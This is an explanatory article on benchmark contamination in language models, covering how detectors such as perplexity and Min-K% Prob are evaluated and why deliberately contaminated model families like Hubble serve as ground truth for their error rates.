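# Deliberately contaminated language models as ground truth for contamination detectors

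## What is benchmark contamination, and how can a check for it be wrong?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and researchers use the share a model answers correctly to measure its ability. Benchmark contamination occurs when those questions, or close versions of them, are in a language model's training data. Contamination makes the score less reliable, because the model can reproduce an answer from its training data without being able to work it out. Researchers have built many checks for contamination, but all of them sometimes flag clean models and sometimes miss contaminated ones.

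A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller and more selective collection, such as questions paired with good answers. The test set is the part of a benchmark that developers should keep out of both stages.

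Definitions of contamination vary slightly. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, count any leak of evaluation data into training data, and distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, explicitly include close variants, since a paraphrase or translation can reveal as much as the original. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, also include answers that a model finds during the test, for example by searching the web. This is a different problem for anyone running a test, because it can occur without any exposure in training, and a search for such exposure will not find it.

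A leak matters because a score does not distinguish ability from prior access to the answers. Angulo and colleagues give the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects, in February 2026. OpenAI had found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description never explicitly asked for, and the model's written reasoning included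 roughly which software version had introduced it.

Leaks can also happen by accident and go unnoticed. The developers of Soofi S, an open German-English model, built a dataset of paraphrased practice questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, has no training portion, but its publishers distribute the whole test set under the default label "train". The developers' software selected data by label, so paraphrased test questions ended up in the dataset, as Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the second of three training phases, which focused on higher-quality data. The rise looked like ordinary progress because it was gradual and smaller than the 18.3-point gain on HumanEval,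 a coding benchmark, over the same period. Outsiders discovered the leak only because the team had published the dataset.

### Probability, loss and perplexity

Few developers publish their training data, so many checks look for traces of exposure in the model's predictions. The raw material is the token log-probability: the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. It is zero when the model was certain and correct, and more negative the less likely the model rated that token. The loss on a text is the average of these values with the sign flipped. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T,

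perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing each token from four equally likely options. If every token gets a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Low perplexity therefore means the text is predictable to the model.

Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a benchmark question that was in the data will tend to have a lower perplexity than it would otherwise have had. An auditor can't measure that difference, because they see only one number per question and have no copy of the same model trained without that question. Some sentences are predictable to any competent model, so a low perplexity alone doesn't show that a question was in the training data. As Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Tells*, raw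 likelihood scores mix up memorization with the predictability of the text.

### The kinds of check and what they need

A detector is any procedure that outputs a score or a verdict on whether an item or a benchmark was in the training data. Most detectors belong to one of four families, and which ones an auditor can use depends largely on what the developer makes available.

- Overlap search looks through the training text for passages shared with the benchmark, usually n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words or tokens. It requires the training corpus.
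- Probability-based checks compute perplexity or a related score for each item and flag items that the model predicts suspiciously well. This is a form of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It requires token probabilities.
- Completion checks supply part of an item, or just its name, and compare what the model writes with the original. They require only text output.
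- Whole-benchmark tests pool evidence over many items. One design asks whether the model gives a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, which a clean model has no reason to do. That design requires probabilities, while others compare scores on the benchmark with scores on freshly written equivalents and so require only the model's answers.

Ravaut and colleagues call access to the full model white-box, access to output probabilities grey-box, and access to text alone black-box. Outsiders increasingly have only black-box access. Lau and colleagues note that the services through which companies offer frontier models expose little or no probability information.

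Each family of checks can be wrong in its own ways. The developers of a training method called SRPO searched their data for 8-grams from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and got three hits. *SRPO* (2026) reports that these turned out to be stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". An overlap search can also miss contamination, because a reworded question may share no long run of words with the original.

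Completion checks are sometimes more conclusive, but they can also match text that a model never trained on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a pretrained model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, that answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including their reference solutions and a typo from the original. This is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the benchmark. But the same procedure also matched 13% to 14% of WinoGrande for all four models tested. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one sentence can produce the other without having trained on it. The study excluded these matches from its severity ratings.

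Ulurmak and Kurban argue that "no contamination detected" describes only what one method found with one level of access, and does not show that the training data was clean.

### Measuring the errors

A check that gives a yes-or-no verdict has four possible outcomes.

| | Item was in the training data (exposed) | Item was not in the training data (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positive | False positive |
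| Detector does not flag it | False negative | True negative |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that the detector flags. The false-negative rate is the share of exposed items that it misses. Power is the probability that the detector flags an exposed item, which equals one minus the false-negative rate; the membership inference literature calls this the true-positive rate. The same definitions apply to whole benchmarks, but there a power figure means little unless the amount of contamination is also given, since a thousand leaked questions are easier to detect than ten.

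To measure these rates, a researcher needs cases where it is known whether the model was trained on the test items. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows this, so some researchers deliberately train models on test items and record which ones they used, as in *Hubble* (2025).

Most detectors output a score for each item, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold flags more exposed items but also more clean ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen exposed item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

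The AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no auditor would use, such as one that flags half of all clean items. Evaluators can instead fix the false-positive rate at a tolerable level and report the true-positive rate there. The two measures can rank detectors differently. Lau and colleagues tested how well their own detector, which uses only text output, and CoDeC, an earlier one that uses probabilities, could separate datasets inside a model's training data from datasets outside it. CoDeC had the slightly higher AUROC, 0.961 against 0.952, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught 70% of the training datasets, while the newer detector caught 89%.

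*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for testing detectors at much lower false-positive rates, such as 0.1% or even 0.001%. At 0.1%, a simple attack based on the loss had a true-positive rate of zero. A detector can therefore perform respectably on average without ever making a confident correct identification.

Statistical tests of a whole benchmark usually report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model were clean. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy testing, gives the example of an auditor who checks 1,000 records with a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Even if nothing leaked, the auditor should expect one flag. Three or more flags would occur by chance about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level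 only if there are at least four. An auditor who always flags at p below 0.05 will have a false-positive rate of about 5%, provided that the test's assumptions hold. One assumption is that the auditor fixed the threshold in advance, because trying several and keeping the most striking result raises the false-positive rate.

The chance that a benchmark is clean depends partly on how common contamination was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that this chance is 3%.

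### Three questions that get merged

People who ask whether a model is contaminated may want to know whether a particular item was in the training data, whether the benchmark was, or whether exposure inflated the score. Evidence about one of these can be weak evidence about the others.

Tests on whole datasets can detect contamination where tests on single items do little better than chance. Lau and colleagues give a statistical reason for this. If exposure makes each question only very slightly more predictable, the effect on any single question is too small to distinguish from the natural variation between questions, but the average effect over a thousand questions may be clear. A positive result for a benchmark therefore does not identify which of its questions leaked, or how many.

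Exposure to a benchmark is also distinct from score inflation. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) treats exposure as a fact about the training data, and defines its effect as the difference between the score with exposure and the score without it. To measure that difference, Singh wrote programming tasks that each depended on an arbitrary private fact, fine-tuned two copies of a model on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The models still got most of the exposed tasks wrong, even though the training data repeated each record 32 times. Their best accuracy on those tasks was about 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. Singh applied the fine-tuning at less than half strength, which presumably reduced the effect.

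Outside such experiments, the score a model would have gotten without exposure is usually unknown. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recomputes each model's results with every leaked item marked wrong. The average for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base over 20 benchmark entries falls from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model drops from first to last of four. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items anyway. The 68.55 is better read as the part of the score that doesn't depend on the detected leaks than as an estimate of what a clean version would have scored. Similarly, the published trajectory for Soofi S doesn't show how much of its 11-point rise on GPQA-Diamond came from the leaked questions.

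### Why a good detector can still be mostly wrong

Suppose an auditor examines 100 benchmarks, 10 of which are contaminated. The detector has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, it flags 8 of the 10 contaminated benchmarks and 4.5 of the 90 clean ones, so 8 of its 12.5 flags, or 64%, are right. Statisticians call this share the precision, or positive predictive value.

Now suppose that only 2 of the 100 are contaminated. The detector is exactly as good as before, and on average it flags 1.6 contaminated benchmarks and 4.9 clean ones. Only about 25% of its flags are right. In general, if a share π of the benchmarks is contaminated,

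precision = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

The share π is the base rate, and it depends on the collection being audited, not on the detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how much the base rate can affect the share of false detections, using an event detector whose output the study could check in full against an official index. On three different pools of candidates, the same detector produced datasets in which 81.7%, 9.0% and 0.0% of the entries were false.

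This is easy to overlook. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that prominent papers on membership inference made this error when they presented their results as evidence of serious privacy risks.

The formula also explains the interest in very low false-positive rates. With 2 contaminated benchmarks in 100, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the precision from 25% to 62% if the power stayed at 80%. In practice the power would fall, because a stricter threshold also misses more of the contaminated benchmarks. An auditor of closed models also does not know the base rate, and the share of benchmarks flagged is a biased estimate of it. In the first example the detector flags 12.5 benchmarks on average when 10 are contaminated, and in the second it flags 6.5 when only 2 are. An auditor can correct for this bias only with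 trustworthy figures for the detector's power and false-positive rate.

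## Why train a model on a test set on purpose?

To measure a detector's error rates, we need to know which items the model trained on, and the exposed and clean items must be alike in every other way. If all the exposed questions were short and all the clean ones long, a program that only counted words would look like an excellent detector.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) turns this into a requirement that, if there were no contamination, someone who saw only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which group it came from. Training a language model is expensive, so most researchers have tried to meet this requirement with models that others had already trained. Most of these attempts have gone wrong, sometimes in ways that took a while to notice.

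### Splitting by date

Text written after a model finished training can't be in its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) used this fact to build WikiMIA, a test set for membership inference. Its 394 clean items are Wikipedia pages about events after January 1, 2023, and its 394 exposed items are event pages from before 2017, which most models released between those dates had presumably trained on.

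The same paper introduced a detector called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text (the bottom 20% in these experiments). The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words. Across five models, its average AUROC on WikiMIA was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain perplexity.

Pages about 2023 tend to mention that year, which is a clue that the model wasn't exposed to them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well classifiers could detect exposure from such clues without ever querying the model. One of these "blind baselines" extracted the dates in each passage and guessed that the passage was exposed if they all fell before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 52.3% of the exposed items. Another used the words in each passage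 but ignored their order. After training on 80% of the labeled passages, it caught 94.7% of the exposed items among the rest. The best published attack (privacy researchers' term for a membership detector) had caught 43.2% on WikiMIA.

A blind baseline has no access to the model, so it can only succeed if the two groups differ as texts. When they differ this much, an attack's accuracy on them is no longer evidence that it detects training data. Min-K% Prob was not necessarily picking up on dates. Unlike the bag-of-words classifier, it did not learn from labeled examples, so it may have detected some real memorization too. But researchers can't tell how much from WikiMIA, and the accuracies they had reported on it can't serve as estimates of power or false-positive rates.

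Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, showed the size of the effect by replacing only the clean items. They used a 12-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models, and Wikipedia passages from its training data. Their best attack had an AUROC of 0.58 when the clean passages came from the same period as the training passages. The same attack had an AUROC of 0.80 when the clean passages came from articles created in or after August 2023.

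A contamination check can appear to have a lower false-positive rate than it really does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model trained on a 2021 exam, and uses questions from a 2026 exam as the clean comparison. The newer questions may mention things that weren't in the model's training data, which would make them harder for the model to predict. A threshold that flags only 5% of them could then flag many more of the 2021 questions, even if the model had never trained on any of those questions.

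Narrowing the gap in dates helps, but not reliably. One group of researchers compared books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, that were all first published between 1850 and 1910. The exposed books had joined the library before February 2019 and the clean ones later. Das and colleagues found that the library had changed its standard preface in the meantime, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". A blind baseline that used such details caught 55.1% of the exposed books at a 1% false-positive rate, and one that used only the text of the books still caught 16.6%.

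Das and colleagues found blind baselines that beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets they examined, though on some the margin was tiny. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *SoK*. They also counted at least ten new attacks whose developers had evaluated them on such data, so the problem affects comparisons between detectors as well as their reported accuracies.

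Another option is to write new questions that match the old ones. GSM1k is a set of math problems commissioned to match an existing benchmark, GSM8K, on human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Braun considers this an acceptable but approximate substitute, since the match may be incomplete. GSM1k also supplies only clean items. It is still unknown whether a given closed model trained on GSM8K, so researchers can't use GSM1k to measure how many exposed items a detector misses.

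Keeping some of the original questions private provides a comparison set written by the same people at the same time, but the comparison may still be unfair. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe a problem with a similar proposal, which uses unpublished drafts of articles or books as the clean comparison. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so a model could train on quotations and discussions of the published version, without training on that version itself, and then predict it better than the drafts. The same could easily happen with a popular benchmark.

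### Held-out parts of open training data

Some developers publish their training data along with a validation set, which they split off at random and did not train on. The best-known example is the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of web pages, papers, code and other text used to train the Pythia models. Because the split is random, the two sets don't differ systematically in date or source, which seems to solve the problem.

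A model may train on much of the text in a held-out document, because different documents often repeat the same passages. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the 7-grams in each validation document also occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia and 76.9% for code from GitHub. It is debatable whether a document is clean when the model has trained on three quarters of its 7-grams. Outside GitHub, attacks on these splits did little better than chance, with AUROCs below 0.6. That could mean either that training leaves little trace or that the training and validation documents hardly differ.

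Duan and colleagues therefore also tried removing validation documents that overlapped too much with the training data. They released the results as part of a benchmark called MIMIR. In the strict version, no remaining validation document shares more than 20% of its 7-grams with the training data. Attacks looked much better on this version, with the best AUROC on GitHub code rising from 0.69 to 0.91.

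Meeus and colleagues ran a bag-of-words classifier on the original split and on both filtered versions. Its AUROCs, rounded to two decimals, were:

| Source of text | Original random split | Mild filter (at most 80% of 13-grams shared) | Strict filter (at most 20% of 7-grams shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| arXiv papers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
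| PubMed Central papers | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| GitHub code | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The strict filter applies only to the clean side, where it removes ordinary documents, which share phrases with many others, and keeps unusual ones. The exposed side still has its ordinary documents, so a classifier can separate the two groups without using the model. Duan and colleagues warned that the strict filter creates this kind of difference and said they were not suggesting that other researchers alter their benchmarks this way. The mild filter seems fine except on GitHub code, where so much text repeats that the surviving documents are mostly outliers. This may be why *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) still describes MIMIR as free of large differences between the groups, a description that is badly wrong for some versions.

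Deduplicating only the training side also causes problems. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one copy if both land in the training set, but both stay if they land in the validation set. Deduplicating the whole collection before splitting it avoids this, but only the developer can do that, and only before training.

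### Stopping partway through training

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem for some open models. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and some save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At each checkpoint, the model has trained on the texts before that point but not on the texts after it. Because the order is random, the two groups of texts come from the same distribution.

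For the Pythia models, they chose the checkpoint at step 97,000. They took exposed texts from earlier steps and clean texts from the next 1,500 or so, stopping about where the training data begins to repeat. They checked the split with four kinds of blind baseline, ranging from word counts to representations produced by a small language model. The AUROCs were between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the text contained no clue to which group it came from.

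On this split, six attacks, including plain loss and Min-K% Prob, had AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513 against five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the 30 AUROCs was significantly above 0.5. On the smallest model, one attack, MoPe, caught 2.5% of the exposed texts at a 1% false-positive rate, but it did worse on larger models. AUROCs for OLMo 7B, a larger open model with different training data, were similar, between 0.490 and 0.521.

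These results are strong evidence that the earlier accuracies came mostly from the datasets, but they don't rule out that training leaves some trace. Each AUROC had a standard error of about 0.013, so a true value of 0.52 could easily have gone unnoticed. Attacks that use more compute can also do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many additional models to learn how predictable each text is to models that have and haven't been trained on it. Their attack succeeded against models with up to a billion parameters, although its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to test it on their split.

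The checkpoint method is probably the best way to test a detector on a model someone else trained, but it lacks much of what a contamination check needs.

- It tests the ordinary documents in the training data, most of which look nothing like benchmark questions with answers.
- The researcher has no control over duplicate counts. Most of the texts occur about once, whereas a popular benchmark may appear on many websites.
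- There is no clean twin. A later checkpoint has trained on the texts in question, but it has also trained on everything else in between, so a change in its score could have other causes.

The method also requires the training data, its exact order and the intermediate checkpoints, which few developers publish.

### What random insertion adds

A researcher who controls the training can instead add a random half of a benchmark's items to the training data and hold back the rest. Braun calls this the only construction that meets the requirement exactly. On average the two halves have the same difficulty, style, age and topics, because chance decided which items went in. The held-back items are therefore matched controls, and the researcher knows every label without inferring it from dates or sources. The original training data must not already contain the benchmark, or some of the "clean" items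 will be exposed as well.

Shi and colleagues ran an insertion experiment in the paper that introduced WikiMIA. They inserted 200 items from each of four benchmarks into about 27 million tokens of ordinary text and held back another 200 from each. After they trained LLaMA 7B, an existing Meta model, on the mixture, their new detector, Min-K% Prob, had an average AUROC of 0.86 and perplexity had 0.84. That lead of 0.02 compares with 0.05 on WikiMIA, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the models and texts were different. LLaMA may also have already trained on some of the items, which would tend to make the inserted and held-out items harder to separate. Still, unlike WikiMIA, the insertion experiment compares detectors on items from the same source.

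Random choice also solves a less obvious problem, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Suppose a model never trained on a certain text, but half of all possible training runs without that text would still make it look very predictable. Every other clean text always looks unpredictable. An auditor who tests the detector on those other texts will find no false positives, although the true false-positive rate for the first text is 50%. Testing more clean texts on the same model won't reveal this error rate.

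The solution is to draw the text itself by lot. Imagine that a benchmark's author writes 100 interchangeable versions of a question, publishes one at random, and later accuses a developer only if the model finds the published version the most predictable of all 100. If the model never trained on it, and nothing else in training depended on the draw, the published version has at most a 1 in 100 chance of coming first, however strangely the model behaves. In general, if there are N versions and the author makes the accusation when the published one ranks among the top k,

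false-positive rate ≤ k / N.

This bound needs no assumptions about the model and no retraining. Randomly inserting benchmark items relies on the same principle. If exposure did not affect a detector's scores, any other random choice of items would have been equally likely to produce the observed gap between exposed and clean items.

Insertion also lets the researcher choose how many times each text appears in the training data. In ordinary training data, the texts that occur most often differ from the rest in other ways. A software license may appear thousands of times, but it is also formulaic, so it is hard to tell why a model predicts it well. *Hubble* avoids this problem by assigning each item a random number of copies, from none to 256.

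The number of times a passage appears in the training data can greatly affect how well a detector works. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose training data included artificial passages inserted by researchers. An attack that compares the model's loss with that of a second model had an AUROC of 0.54 for passages inserted 10 times, 0.62 at 100 times and 0.70 at 1,000 times. A single accuracy figure for all the inserted passages would have hidden these differences.

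Finally, a researcher who also trains a clean twin can measure how much the exposure changed the score. Comparing exposed and clean items within one model isn't always enough, because training on half of a benchmark may affect performance on the other half. *Hubble* found small gains on held-back items in PopQA and losses in WinoGrande. A twin trained on neither half shows what the model would have scored on both without the exposure. The two copies in Singh's experiment served a similar purpose but took less compute because they were fine-tuned.

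### Are artificial leaks too artificial?

Researchers usually insert complete, exact copies of test questions, whereas a real leak may be a paraphrase of a question, the article it was based on, or a forum thread about the answer. Inserted copies may also stand out from the text around them. Shi and colleagues found that their inserted benchmark items became easier to detect as they added more ordinary text, whereas inserted news articles became harder to detect. Their explanation is that the benchmark items were outliers, which models memorize especially well. Meeus and colleagues raise a similar concern about the passages in CroissantLLM, which were less predictable than natural text, and suggest that results on such passages may represent a worst case.

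Power measured on inserted items may well overstate a detector's power to find natural leaks. The false-positive rate is less affected because the clean items are real, unaltered benchmark questions, although it can still differ between models. A poor result is informative even when the leak is artificial. If a detector can't find exact copies that a model trained on many times, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a model that may have trained on a few paraphrases.

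## How are deliberately contaminated models built?

Hubble is a family of 23 open language models that researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems released in October 2025. The team deliberately added text, including test sets, to the training data of most of the models. The rest are matching models trained without it. The added text also includes book passages, biographies and chat logs, because the team wanted to study copyright and privacy with the same models. Hubble is probably the most complete public example of deliberate contamination.

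The team removed existing copies of the items from the training text, inserted a randomly chosen number of copies of each item, and trained one model with the insertions and one without.

### Removing the copies that are already there

The base text is about 500 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages. Web pages often contain benchmark questions, and leaving those questions in would have exposed the model to some of the items that were supposed to be clean.

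Before inserting texts, *Hubble* searched the corpus for them and deleted the documents that matched. A text of up to 40 tokens had to match in full. For longer texts, a shared run of half the length was enough. The search for a 100-token passage, for example, looked for 50-token runs starting at every 25th token. The whole process removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

Test items are often so short that deleting every matching page would have removed too much ordinary text. The team dropped these items from the experiment instead. Unlike the strict MIMIR filter, this filter affected the exposed and clean sides equally, because the team dropped items before deciding which would be exposed. The remaining items may still be a little less typical of their benchmark.

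The team inspected the matched documents by hand and confirmed that the matches were real. Inspecting matches can't reveal copies that the search missed, which would probably include any reworded or translated questions. As a further precaution, the team included two test sets, ELLie and MUNCH, published after the web text's cutoff date.

### Drawing lots for the number of copies

Each item then received a random duplicate count of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, though smaller datasets skipped some levels. By design, for every item with 256 copies, there are roughly 2 with 64, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with one and 28 with none. About half of the items are therefore clean, and the few items with 256 copies account for about half of all inserted copies.

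The team aimed for more than 1,000 items at each of the two lowest levels, because the effect of a single copy is too weak to detect in a small sample. At 256 copies, models memorize the text so strongly that a tenth as many items usually gives a precise enough estimate.

Random assignment works only if exposure to one item reveals nothing about another. ELLie, which tests whether a model understands sentences that leave words out, did not meet this condition because many of its items share the same first sentence and have a different second one. Such items often received different duplicate counts, so a model could train on 16 copies of one item and none of another that was nearly identical. The clean models' accuracy on ELLie was close to zero, but the contaminated models correctly answered more than half of even the items with zero copies. The team concluded that ELLie was unusable for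 studying how the size of the training corpus affects memorization.

WinoGrande's paired sentences could have caused the same problem, but the team knew about the pairs and used only one item from each. Anyone building such a model should first look for related items, then randomly assign whole groups of them. A search for exact duplicates won't find related items, and ELLie had passed the team's deduplication check.

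### Splicing the items into the training text

The Hubble models train on fixed-length sequences of 2,048 tokens, each made of several documents joined together with a marker between them. For each copy of an item, the team picked a random sequence, chose a gap between two documents, and placed the item there with markers on both sides. It then cut the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the item.

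This makes the item look like a short web page. If the team had pasted it into the middle of a blog post, the abrupt change of subject could have affected how well the model memorized it. Hubble's insertions still differ slightly from ordinary documents. An inserted item is never split across two sequences, though ordinary documents sometimes are, and no sequence contains more than one insertion. Both differences may make the items a little easier to memorize.

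Counting every copy, the insertions total 79.9 million tokens in about 818,000 sequences, which is 0.08% of a 100-billion-token training run and 0.016% of a 500-billion-token run. The share is best kept small because repeated text can damage a model, and a damaged model would not represent well a normal one that has seen a few leaked questions. Earlier research found clear losses in performance when more than 3% of the training data was repeated.

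### Training the clean twin

The clean twin, which the team calls the "standard" model, trains on the same sequences in the same order without the insertions. The two models' training data differ only in the inserted items and the ordinary text that those items pushed off the ends of their sequences. The insertions barely changed general ability. With 1 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, both twins scored 40% on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark that the team had not inserted.

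A clean twin can also be used to check the random selection of items. The team ran four detectors on the clean 8-billion-parameter model, using the contaminated model's labels for which items were exposed. The detectors should do no better than chance, because the clean model trained on none of the items. Across three kinds of inserted text, the AUROCs were between 0.495 and 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

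When the team counted only the items with 256 copies as exposed, the AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.545. Nothing had leaked into this model either, so the wider spread presumably comes from the small number of items. An AUROC of 0.54 in a group of that size is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

Hubble has only one pair of models for each combination of size and training length. Any change to the training data, however harmless, can shift a model's scores slightly, and a single pair isn't enough to measure that effect. Small differences between paired models therefore deserve some caution.

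### The models and the test sets

The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two training lengths (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two kinds of data (standard or "perturbed", the team's word for contaminated). The inserted test sets include both old and new benchmarks.

| Test set | Task | What the team inserted |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Answer factual questions in free text | The question and its answer |
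| WinoGrande, fill-in format | Choose which of two options fits a blank in a sentence | The sentence with the blank filled in correctly |
| WinoGrande, multiple-choice format | The same, on different items | The sentence, both options and the correct answer |
| MMLU | Answer four-option questions in 57 subjects | The question as a test would present it, with the answer |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible of four continuations | The text with the correct continuation |
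| PIQA | Choose the better of two answers about everyday physical tasks | The query with the correct answer |
| ELLie | Understand sentences that leave words out | The sentences |
| MUNCH | Tell an apt metaphorical word from an inapt synonym | The sentence with the apt word |

In most cases the Hubble models trained on the answer along with the question, so they provide little evidence about leaks of questions alone. The two WinoGrande formats let researchers test whether exposure in one format affects the score in the other. MUNCH was too easy to reveal much about scores, since even the clean core models got more than 96% of it right.

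The other 15 models each vary one part of the design, and all of them trained on 100 billion tokens.

- Six timing models, with 1 billion parameters each, received the insertions only during one half or one quarter of training.
- Two paraphrase models, one of each size, trained on reworded MMLU questions and biographies instead of exact copies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote nearly all of the rewordings, a new one for each copy.
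- Three interference models, with 1 billion parameters each, received only the copyright texts, only the private information or only the test sets.
- Four architecture models have half or twice the usual number of layers but about the same number of parameters. Each contaminated model has its own clean twin.

The project used about 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU hours, or about a day and a half on 32 GPUs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens took 7,620 GPU hours, or about five days on 64 GPUs. If GPU hours grow in proportion to the number of tokens, the 23 released models took roughly 130,000 hours, more than half of them for the two 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. The remaining hours presumably went into trial runs and testing.

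Even the longest runs used far less data than commercial training does. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many.

### Do the insertions affect one another?

Putting eight kinds of test items, along with books, biographies and chats, into one model's training data saves a lot of computing, but heavy exposure to one text could change how well the model memorizes another. The team checked for this with the interference models, each trained on only one category: copyright texts, private information or test sets. In each category, the core model trained on everything behaved like the model trained on that category alone.

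This check compares averages over large categories. The test-set-only model was trained on every test set, so comparing it with the core model can't show whether, say, the HellaSwag items affected the PIQA score. The check also couldn't detect the ELLie problem, because the related items were all in the same category.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) studied this kind of interference more directly. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments in that single run. One experiment inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Others planted invented facts, secret trigger phrases or strings for measuring privacy leaks. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data.

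They defined independence as follows. Let Yᵢ(S) be the result of experiment i when the training run includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same probability distribution.

Experiments that share a training run are independent if adding the others doesn't change any one experiment's result. Testing this fully would require a separate training run for every combination, which would defeat the purpose of sharing a run. Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained checkpoint and trained it for a few more steps with about 1% of the text coming from one experiment, then measured the results of all ten. They repeated this for each of the other experiments, and then with all ten inserted at once. If experiment A affects experiment B, B's result should change when only A's data is present.

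They found no significant effects of one experiment on another, although the test was unsuitable for one of the ten, which concerned verbatim memorization. When they applied the same test to a collection of benchmarks, however, training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Training on all the benchmarks together also raised scores more, on average, than training on each one alone.

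When a model is contaminated with several benchmarks at once, training on one may make held-back items from a related one easier, so that they are no longer a fair clean baseline. Running a short test for this effect before the full training run seems well worth the small effort, though it could miss effects that are weak or build up slowly.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated five experiments that other researchers had run separately, and found the same patterns. In the contamination experiment, four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point and 144 copies by 19 points. These effects were smaller than in the original study.

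The main model did not need a newly trained clean twin, because the public OLMo-2-1B had been trained on the same data in the same order. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the original scored 55.51% and the retrained model scored 55.15%. The drawback of using an existing model as the twin is that benchmark questions already in its training data cannot be removed.

### Cheaper routes

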